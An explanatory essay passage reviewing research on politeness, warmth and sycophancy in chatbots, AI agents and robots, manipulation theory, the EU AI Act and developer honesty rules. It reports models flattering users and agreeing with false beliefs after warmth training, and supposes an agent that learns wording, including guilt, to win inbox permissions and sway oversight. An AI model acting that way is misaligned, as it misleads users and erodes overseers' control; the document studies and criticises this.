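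## Courtesy in language models and AI agents

The robots in the earlier cases mostly spoke lines that a person had written for them, and Robovie, the robot that managed a queue in a guard's uniform, could only repeat its request. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, composes its own sentences, so nobody at the company can read all of its polite phrases before users do. It can also adapt its wording to the person, for example by apologising at length to a worried parent and briefly to an impatient engineer. If one approach fails, it can try another later in the conversation.

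### Script, style and strategy

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks in other software, to change a train booking. The agent politely asks to read the person's email. Its politeness could have several causes.

An AI agent's polite request may be a fixed script, such as "May I read your inbox to find the booking?", which someone at the company wrote and every user sees. It may also reflect a trained style. The model composes "Happy to help! Would it be all right if I had a quick look at your inbox?" because the developer rewarded replies like it during training, and it uses the same tone to explain a recipe. Or the agent may choose a phrase because it is more likely to get a yes. If the person has already refused once and has mentioned a long day, the agent might write "You must be exhausted. Let me sort this out, all I need is your inbox".

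A tester can check whether an agent's sympathy is a style or a strategy by comparing how it behaves when it needs the inbox and when it doesn't. The sympathy is part of the agent's style if it stays the same in both cases, and a strategy if it appears only when the agent needs something.

Training can blur this difference. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), replies that match a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and training for such ratings can make a model less truthful. A model may flatter everyone because raters scored flattering replies higher, even if nobody at the company intended it and the model isn't planning anything.

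### Three ways for a chatbot to say sorry

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested which apologies people prefer from a chatbot. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot in a mistake. In one, the chatbot overlooks the time zone of her reservation. In another, she says she likes solving problems and working in teams, it suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In the third, it recommends an article that doesn't exist.

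The rote apology was "I'm sorry", followed by the correction. The explanatory apology added a cause, such as the time difference or stereotypes in the training data. The empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might affect people. For each mistake, participants compared every pair of apologies and chose one from each pair.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Significant differences |
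|---|---|---|
| Wrong time zone | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Overall, people preferred the explanatory apology, and about half of those who chose it said they appreciated the explanation. But for the career advice, some thought blaming the training data sounded like an excuse, much as people held a junior AI team member more responsible when it blamed something else. Some didn't think the career advice needed an apology.

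Preferences also depended on the person. People who enjoy chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, while those who want to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour were more likely to choose the explanatory one. Among those who chose the rote apology, 61 per cent liked that it was short and direct. Unlike a scripted chatbot, one that composes its own apologies could try to suit all of these people.

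But people's preference for an apology does not show that the chatbot has corrected its behaviour. The researchers wrote all the apologies themselves, and the same successful correction followed each one. Participants never saw whether the chatbot made the mistake again. A developer who trained a model on these choices would get apologies that people like better, but the model might still invent articles as often as before.

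In the explanatory version of the invented-article example, the chatbot says that it generates replies from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This is a good reason to check its next recommendation, but when the chatbot recommends another article, Alice replies, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!"

When a real language model explains its own mistake, the explanation may also be wrong. The model can write a plausible account without having examined what caused the error, whereas an engineer can check a delivery robot's records to find out why it went to the wrong room. People are still likely to prefer the plausible account to a bare "sorry". Apologising also doesn't change the model. It may avoid the mistake for the rest of the conversation, but it can repeat it with the next user unless the product stores a note or the developer changes the system.

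### Training a model to be warm

Unlike a single apology, a trained style can affect every reply a model gives. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model sound friendlier also changes what it tells people. They instructed a language model to make ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then gave five existing models further training (fine-tuning) on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

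The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap was often wider when the researchers added a personal remark or a false belief to the question.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
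|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one illustration, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they are right. The study's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but that range describes the worst cases better than the average question.

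Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. In the most important one, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm versions matched the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

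Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training conversations, which look very different from the test questions. Unlike the earlier study, they also trained models on the conversations with the replies left unchanged. Three of their tests covered the same subjects as the earlier ones: general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine. Averaged over these tests and three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the unchanged replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so the warm wording did no additional harm on average.

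Both studies may be right, because Shi and colleagues trained only small models, while the comparison with cold training used larger ones. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any training of this kind, and larger ones mainly after training for warmth. Repeating the unchanged-replies comparison on a large model would help settle this.

Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth can do harm even when a model hasn't been trained to be warm. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score for general knowledge fell from 73 to 62 per cent. It scored best on general knowledge when told to be warm about feelings but direct about facts. But the effects varied between models. With the warm instruction, a small Llama model did much better at mathematics but only half as well at medical reasoning.

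*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made four models both warmer and safer, although their scores on a knowledge test fell modestly.

The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now in use, so the error rates are out of date. The researchers defined warmth as empathy, informality and validation, which is close to what Brown and Levinson call positive politeness. Neither this study nor the one by Shi and colleagues tested formal courtesy on its own, so they provide no evidence that saying "please" makes a model less accurate.

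### Flattery as saving face

Sycophancy is the tendency of models to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a user who thinks the Earth is flat. It is easy to detect when a question has a right answer, but requests for personal advice often don't have one. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, therefore used the idea of face from politeness theory and defined social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. A reply can protect positive face by reassuring users or taking their side. It can protect negative face by hedging, suggesting nothing that would change their situation, or not questioning their assumptions.

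The researchers built a test called ELEPHANT and used it to compare replies from eight models with replies from people. The table shows the averages for 3,027 requests for advice.

| What the reply did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassured the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged its advice | 87% | 20% |
| Suggested only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

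The people's replies were not necessarily better, so the researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 42 per cent of the cases where people had judged the poster to be at fault. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. One person replied that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

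Hedging suits the cleaning robot's request because the traveller needs a chance to say no. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner who steals from them wants an opinion. If the chatbot only hints at one, it avoids imposing on them but may not give them the help they asked for.

However, *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. *FIGS* used a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to write cold replies that would score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's measures of validation, hedging and acceptance of the user's assumptions. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. A developer who trained a model only to do well on ELEPHANT might therefore make it curt without improving its advice.

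Results may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences in sycophancy between the ordinary chat page and the developer interface. A test through one may not show how the model responds to people who use the other.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Compared with the others, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, which gives companies little reason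 to make their chatbots more critical.

The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75 per cent of people who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering ones. The letters are better evidence than a rating of willingness, although writing an apology in an experiment is easier than apologising to a friend.

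The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. That would not always be an improvement, since people who describe a real conflict are sometimes in the right.

### When only the tone changes

In another of these experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied the tone separately from the content. The 804 participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Participants who read a reply taking their side felt 62 per cent more in the right and were 28 per cent less willing to make amends. The tone had no significant effect on either. So a chatbot can apparently be friendly while telling people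 they were wrong, and making a flattering chatbot sound more neutral would not remove the harm.

The results are different for factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten by a model to begin with "Amazing question!" and include emotional words and emojis. Participants could check the answers by searching the web or using another chatbot.

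When the chatbot was wrong, a warm style roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (p = 0.030). But the warm style didn't significantly increase the number of wrong answers people gave. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth increased agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, although the result for right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, rather than worse at spotting errors. The estimates are also less certain than the p-values suggest, because the researchers adjusted for how confident people felt and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. People gave these ratings after reading the chatbot's answer, so its tone may have affected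 the ratings too.

This is the closest test so far of whether courtesy alone makes people accept a wrong answer, but it used emojis and enthusiasm, which are not the same as politeness. A formal phrase such as "I'm afraid the sources disagree on this" might make people more careful.

A friendly manner may be riskier when people already know something about the subject. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports an experiment with community health workers in India. On straightforward questions, such as when to vaccinate a child, the workers trusted 90 per cent of the incorrect advice from a chatbot that presented itself as a friend, significantly more than from a neutral one. The researchers suggest that the friendly tone worked like a colleague's nod and discouraged the workers from thinking further. But a chatbot that acts as a friend claims a relationship as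 well as being polite, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone either.

Politeness can also make advice more persuasive. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) reports that when Cox and colleagues compared chatbot tones, the polite one persuaded people most and provoked the least anger and surprise. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), one participant said that a polite chatbot's suggestions made them "feel like I was in charge of my final decision". This supports the idea that courtesy works by avoiding reactance. Avoiding reactance is useful when the advice is good, but feeling in charge could also make someone less suspicious of bad advice.

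### An agent asks for permission

Agreeing to an agent's request can have more serious consequences than agreeing with a chatbot, because the agent may then spend money, delete files or read private messages. The interviews and survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people deciding whether to agree consider the risk, the task and how much the agent would be allowed to do. How closely they watch the agent afterwards also depends on trust, time and fatigue. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

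None of this work tests whether people approve more requests when the agent asks politely. This gap is important because an agent that composes its own requests could learn which wording gets approval. Trust also affects how closely users watch the agent, so a pleasant manner could influence their oversight even after they approve a request.

Researchers could adapt the experiment in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), in which participants made 20 decisions about sharing data with an agent. In five of them, the agent asked for data it didn't need. The adapted version could compare a plain request, a scripted polite one, and one that a model writes for each participant to get the request approved.

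The important result would be the difference in approval rates between necessary and unnecessary requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that people approve 90 per cent of necessary requests and 30 per cent of unnecessary ones when the wording is plain. If the composed wording raised these rates to 95 and 60 per cent, most of the additional approvals would be mistakes, even if users said they liked the agent better. The experiment should also let the agent ask again after a refusal, since a model can offer a new reason each time and a tired user may eventually give in.

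### What depends on a body

Some findings about robots probably apply to chatbots as well. Orders from either can provoke reactance. A pleasant manner can increase trust without any improvement in reliability, and an explanation can sound like an excuse. A refusal also has to be clear, whether it comes from a robot or from an AI agent that won't send a threatening email.

Other findings depend on people sharing a physical space with a machine. A chatbot doesn't block anyone's way to a locker or take someone's place in a lift, so the experiments on stepping aside offer little evidence about whether people will give it access to their email. A robot's size can affect how acceptable people find it, as with the Roomba, and a chatbot has no size. Closing a chat window is also easier than ignoring a robot waiting beside you.

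Physical mistakes are also easier to notice. A worker can see that a robot has brought the wrong brick, but an invented article looks real until someone searches for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students who received feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant learned to rely less on one that misled them. In a second experiment without feedback, the assistant shifted participants' confidence towards its own position by 43 to 46 percentage points, whether it had been helpful, unhelpful or both. The experiments did not vary politeness, but if a chatbot's courtesy does win it undeserved trust, that trust may last longer than trust in a robot whose mistakes are easy to see.

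People who use a chatbot have usually chosen to, unlike the pedestrians who meet a delivery robot. But an agent that sends messages for its user also contacts people who haven't chosen to deal with it. If it writes "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly move our meeting?", the recipient has to read the message, check a calendar and answer. Pedestrians can see that a robot is asking them for a favour, but the recipient may not know that a machine wrote the apology, or that it sent similar ones to twenty other people that morning.

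## When courtesy becomes manipulation, and the rules that apply

An AI agent that writes "I'm so sorry to trouble you" to a stranger may just be polite, or it may be using an apology that nobody feels to get a favour the stranger would otherwise refuse. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's judgement instead of informing it. They disagree about how it does so, and some lines robots use count as manipulation on one account but not on another.

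### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, without the person noticing or being able to discover it easily. Persuasion and coercion are both open. Deception is one kind of hidden influence, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother is coming to visit.

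Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people usually notice them. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, but that is hard to believe of the teenager.

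In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes three "levers" that a manipulator works: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Manipulating people means trying to move them away from these ideals, whether or not they notice. In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, and she may know exactly what Hansel wants, but he sulks so that her sympathy will give his preference more weight than it deserves.

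In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) counts a statement as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to think a choice through. He objects that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity and may lead them to serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. The word "sufficiently" is imprecise. A pedestrian may decide in a second whether to step round a robot, and a robot that demanded more reflection would be a nuisance. How much thought a request should prompt must therefore depend on what the person could lose by agreeing.

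Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor would otherwise be upset. This account would cover the station robot that grew louder until people turned to look. In later work, Noggle argues that such pressure makes people act against their better judgement, which is a kind of mistake. But someone who moves because a robot won't stop asking may not be making a mistake, since moving may be the quickest way to make it stop.

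### Six scripts

The table applies the three accounts to six things a robot might say. It assumes that the company knows whether each line is true.

| Script | Hidden influence | Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Too little deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain appeal: "Would you please let me go first?" | No, the request is open | No, if people really can refuse | No, for a small favour |
| Appeal with a true reason: "I have to clean here, would you please let me pass?" | No | No | No, it gives people something to weigh |
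| Plea for sympathy: "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job" | Disputed, because the appeal to pity is open | Yes, the pity doesn't fit the facts | Probably, because pity takes the place of a reason |
| Empty threat: "Otherwise I have to call the security service!" from a robot that can't call anyone | Yes, by deception | Yes, a false belief and needless fear | Disputed, because people may think hard about a false danger |
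| "It won't happen again", with no fix | Yes, by deception | Yes, a false belief | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Thanks after help | No | No | No, the person has already decided |

The accounts differ most clearly over the plea for sympathy, which people at the station disliked. A traveller can easily tell that the line is meant to elicit pity, so the hidden-influence account has trouble explaining what is wrong with it. Its defenders could answer that the company conceals why it chose the line, but companies rarely explain why they chose any of their lines. Noggle's account handles the case better. The line asks for pity over a hardship the robot doesn't have, which is objectionable even if the traveller realises this and feels sorry anyway.

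Sunstein's definition fits the empty threat least well. A traveller might consider carefully whether standing there is worth an argument with a guard, and reason soundly from a false premise that the robot supplied. A threat that the robot could carry out would be closer to pressure or coercion than to trickery.

Whether the broken promise is manipulative depends on what the company knew. An engineer who wrongly believes she has fixed the fault has made an honest mistake. A company that makes its robot promise improvement after every failure, without checking whether the fault is fixed, has less excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that to manipulate someone, a person need only aim to get their way and be reckless about the means. On her view, the company could be manipulating people even if it never meant to deceive them.

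Calling a line manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Many philosophers think good consequences can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone, but that people should still choose an honest method if one is available. If a robot's show of fear were the only way to get people out of a burning building, few would object. That justification doesn't apply to the cleaning robot, which can ask politely and say truthfully that it needs to clean the floor.

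### The case for harmless manners

The best defence of scripted politeness is that it misleads hardly anyone. "Sorry to bother you" is a convention, like dressing up for a job interview. Smart clothes reveal little about what a candidate is usually like, but it would be odd to call wearing them manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts much everyday tact as manipulation, including using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities, but concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad because social life depends on it.

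Human service staff follow scripts too, and a receptionist who has asked "How may I help you?" two hundred times that day isn't deceiving the next visitor. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, mention a similar argument about nursing, that people want nurses to behave kindly every time without insisting that they always feel kind. It seems strange to forbid a robot to say "I'm sorry about the wait" when a tired nurse may say it.

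Interviews in Germany support this defence. Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, asked 17 people about politeness in general, then showed them a Furhat robot, a talking head without a body, and asked what they expected of it. Sixteen said other people, such as programmers or companies, controlled its behaviour. Sixteen also described its politeness, or lack of it, as serving its function, and 13 mentioned that it had no feelings. One person said the robot wasn't polite, though perhaps the people who programmed it were.

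The interviewees distinguished two kinds of politeness between people. Adaptive politeness responds to the individual, for example through attentive listening or a white lie. Rule-governed politeness consists of learned forms such as "please" and "thank you". They mostly expected only the rule-governed kind from a robot. Many also expected it to be neutral and informative, and eight thought its politeness would stay constant, because a robot doesn't get hungry or have a bad day.

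If most people understand robot politeness in this way, "please" creates no false belief about the robot's feelings and isn't manipulation under Noggle's account. But 13 of the 17 participants were students, their average age was 29, and most had used voice assistants. They also gave their expectations before interacting with the robot. Fifteen then had a short conversation with it, and of the 11 who said clearly whether their expectations had changed, five said they had.

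The defence is also limited to conventions everyone knows, such as "please", "excuse me" and a brief "sorry". It doesn't cover a claim of poverty or a threat to call security, because there is no convention that listeners should ignore these. Six interviewees even expected a robot to be less than honest to spare someone's feelings, so people who expect a robot to follow rules of politeness may still be unable to tell which statements to take literally.

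A company might also argue that it has to choose some wording, and that any wording will influence people. Defenders of nudges, which steer choices without removing options, argue similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but isn't therefore entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a company can't avoid influencing people through a robot's wording, but it still chooses whether to use a true reason or a false plea.

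### Knowing that it is a script

Berzuk and colleagues argue that information may not protect people, because some social reactions to robots are hard to suppress. In one experiment they describe, a robot told people to keep doing a dull task they were free to stop. Almost half kept obeying after protesting, and some participants thought the robot was broken or mistaken. In another, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got almost 30 per cent more of their time.

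These experiments show that robots can influence people, but neither compared people who knew how the influence worked with people who didn't. The closest evidence comes from the online quiz, in which people found an insulting Pepper just as unsociable when they knew a programmer had written its lines. But Heyselaar's failure to replicate the classic result on politeness to computers suggests that automatic reactions to machines can fade. A warning may work for some reactions and people but not others.

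Software designed to mislead people raises the same problem. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, cite research in which such designs manipulated users who were aware of them. Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, note that many people know websites and algorithms are manipulating them, and conclude that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an influence people know about becomes an ordinary part of their decision. If some influences still work against people's judgement after disclosure, a company cannot make a robot's scripted line acceptable just by explaining it.

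*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it. This seems right for small favours to robots. A traveller who steps aside for a robot out of misplaced pity can still run their own life, but the robot has obtained the favour under false pretences.

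### People who never agreed to the encounter

A customer who orders a meal has at least accepted the delivery company's terms, but a pedestrian in the robot's path has not. Berzuk and colleagues, who write from a Canadian legal perspective, explain the difference using contract law and tort law. Contract law covers obligations that people agree to, and a valid contract requires both sides to understand its essential terms. Tort law covers duties that people owe to others without any agreement. In the classic British case, a woman became ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail, and the court held that the manufacturer owed a duty of care to everyone who might drink its product.

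A robot company's duty to pedestrians is of this second kind, because they never get a chance to accept or reject its methods. A notice in the customer's app doesn't help them. Berzuk and colleagues suggest that firms may owe more when they profit from a risk they create, as a bar does when it keeps serving a drunk customer. A polite robot is much less dangerous than a bar, so the analogy supports a duty not to exploit people's social instincts more than it supports compensation for a second of lost time.

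Who gains also matters. According to HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, an overview of values in human–robot interaction, a common worry is that robots will serve the company that made them rather than the people they influence. When a delivery robot asks a pedestrian for a favour, the company saves the time that the pedestrian gives up. A human courier asking for the same favour may feel embarrassed and can abandon the script, whereas a robot can repeat the most effective line all day without either restraint.

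### Four levels of pretending to be human

Babel, who led the station study, has since proposed a way to judge such scripts with Saunderson and Rismani. Their paper, *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), sorts machines by the human qualities they are presented as having.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
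| 0 | No human qualities | A delivery robot that doesn't speak | There is no claim to justify |
| 1 | A human manner, but openly a machine | An assistant that reminds users it is just a robot | Most applications |
| 2 | Goals of its own, without any correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as health or learning |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die", said to prevent a suicide | Rare cases where it is absolutely necessary |

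They place the station robot's "poor cleaner" line at level 2, because it implies a deeper inner state without stating one. They place a joke from the kitchen experiment at level 3. The robot said that if the person left now, it could vacuum quickly and would like to party with them afterwards.

Because the framework ranks statements by what a machine claims, it can place an obvious joke above a more misleading plea. Hardly anyone will believe that a vacuum cleaner wants to go to a party, but some people may feel sorry for the poor cleaner. The scale is also too coarse for everyday courtesy. Babel and colleagues treat "I" and "my" as possible claims to agency, so "May I go first?" could reach level 2 unless the robot adds that it is only a machine. The pedestrian already knows that, so the reminder would only make the request longer.

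According to Berzuk and colleagues, the philosopher John Danaher finds it more troubling for a robot to hide an ability it has than to pretend to have one it lacks. His worst case is a robot that turns its painted eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. On this view, a delivery robot's "Excuse me" is harmless, but a friendly face that distracts people from its cameras is a betrayal. Berzuk and colleagues object that pretended abilities can also be harmful, because they may lead people to trust a robot too much. A pedestrian who wrongly thinks a robot has seen them could get hurt.

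Babel and colleagues want explicit consent at every level, preferably through a conversation about the machine's goals, methods and risks. This is reasonable for a robot that will coach someone for months, but on a pavement the conversation would take far longer than stepping aside. A robot in a public place therefore cannot meet the condition they set for the more deceptive levels, and the practical answer is to give it lines that are acceptable without consent.

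### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Babel and colleagues suggest that a machine at level 3 may already break European law. The main provision is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. The European Commission's guidelines on it, published in February 2025, aren't binding but explain how the Commission interprets the law. A polite request falls under the ban only if it meets every condition in the article.

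The article applies only to an AI system that someone puts on the market, puts into service or uses. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. A loudspeaker that plays "Excuse me" every ten seconds doesn't do this, but a robot that recognises a person in its way and selects a line probably does, even if a human wrote every line.

The system must also use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A plain appeal uses none of these, and neither does an appeal that gives a true reason. Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open and accurate. The empty threat and the false promise are the most likely to count as deceptive, and the plea for sympathy is arguable.

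Next, the technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Good intentions don't excuse a company if its technique has that effect. People must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An empty threat could meet both conditions, since a traveller who moves to avoid a security guard has acted on false information and might otherwise have stayed.

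Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people are. Most polite requests don't meet this condition. A traveller who steps aside for a robot with a sad story loses a few seconds. Even the false threat to call security would rarely do significant harm, though it could frighten someone badly.

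A courteous lie could cause significant harm. Suppose a company has its robot tell a blind pedestrian "Please go ahead, the road is clear" whether or not its sensors have checked. The pedestrian might step in front of a car. An AI companion could also claim to be heartbroken to get a lonely user's savings. In both cases, the friendly tone matters less than the false statement and what the person stands to lose.

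Babel and colleagues describe Article 5 as banning manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and harm autonomy. This makes the ban sound wider than it is, because a machine that claims to have feelings does not breach it unless significant harm is involved. They are more accurate when they call such machines legally questionable, since much depends on how the machines are used. Article 5's separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation also requires significant harm.

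European consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act, because it prohibits misleading commercial practices that affect what people buy. But a delivery robot's false plea to a pedestrian to step aside can fall outside both laws, because the pedestrian isn't buying anything and the harm is too small for the AI Act.

### What people must be told

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 of the AI Act requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

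The exception covers most of the robots in the experiments, because people can see that something like a knee-high box on six wheels is a machine. The duty matters more for an AI agent that telephones a restaurant or writes to a colleague, because the recipient may have no other way to tell that it is an AI. If the agent writes "I'm so sorry to trouble you", a disclosure at the start of the message lets the recipient decide how much weight to give the apology.

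Article 50 doesn't require a machine to disclose who wrote its polite phrases, whom its request benefits, or whether the person is free to refuse. A delivery robot can comply without telling pedestrians that they have the right of way, though knowing this matters much more to them than knowing whether the robot is AI.

### Systems that write their own courtesies

People know whom to hold responsible when a company writes a false plea, but it is harder to tell when a system finds the plea by itself. Suppose a program tries hundreds of ways to ask for access to a user's inbox and keeps whichever gets the most approvals. It might settle on making users feel guilty, even though nobody at the company chose that approach and the program may have no intentions.

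The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. One is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that it does, so the program isn't manipulating anyone. A third is to call the program's behaviour manipulation in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by a method used regardless of whether it reveals reasons to the person. This fits the inbox example, because the program selects only for approvals, whether or not users had a good reason to approve. The company can also be at fault for not taking enough care to prevent this, whether or not the program's behaviour counts as manipulation.

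Developers have written rules for such cases. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave, sets a higher standard of honesty than ordinary manners do. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as pretending to like a disappointing gift. It may influence people through evidence, argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

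This would allow a model to say "I can only change your booking if I can see the confirmation", but not "I'll be so disappointed if you say no" when it has no good grounds for the claim. The relevance requirement is close to Noggle's account of manipulation, and the disclosure test is close to the hidden-influence account. Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation. This applies to the recipient of an agent's apologetic email, who is in much the same position as a pedestrian encountering a robot.

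Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, and should influence the people who direct it only by legitimate means. An agent that flatters someone into granting a permission would break this rule even if the permission turned out to be useful. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, similarly prohibited a model from steering users towards its own agenda, and listed psychological manipulation as one way of doing so. OpenAI has since revised the document.

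These documents state what the companies want, but models don't always comply, as the research on flattery shows. They also apply to the companies' own models, while a delivery robot may combine a language model from one firm with rules from another. If the operator rewards the robot for every pedestrian who steps aside, that incentive may work against the honesty the model's developer intended.

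### Norms that a designer could test

Berzuk and colleagues propose two goals for designers. A robot should seem to have only the abilities it has, and it should leave people free to make their own decisions. Five more specific norms would apply these goals to polite requests.

A robot should give only true reasons for its requests. It can say "I have to clean here" if cleaning is the next task on its list, and "This delivery is urgent" only if the delivery is more urgent than usual. An auditor could check this by comparing a sample of the robot's statements with its records. A robot that claims urgency on 95 per cent of its trips is probably misleading people, unless it works somewhere like a hospital, where most deliveries may be urgent.

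A robot should not invent feelings or threats. It can still say a conventional "sorry", which doesn't appeal to pity, but not "I'm just a poor cleaner". A company that thinks such a line is harmless can test it by telling half of the participants beforehand that the robot has no hardships and that a designer chose the line because pity makes people comply. If fewer people step aside in that half than in the other, the line's effect depends on people not knowing this. If just as many do, the company should still ask them whether they thought their pity was justified, since a line can influence people even when they know why it was chosen.

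Refusing should be easy. On a pavement, a robot should treat someone who stays put as having said no, and go round or wait without asking again. A person who is deaf, doesn't speak the language or can't move quickly should not have to explain anything. The robot in the lift experiment broke this rule when it asked to go first and then took the lift from people who had refused. An agent that requests access to an inbox should make "no" as visible as "yes", and ask again only if something relevant has changed.

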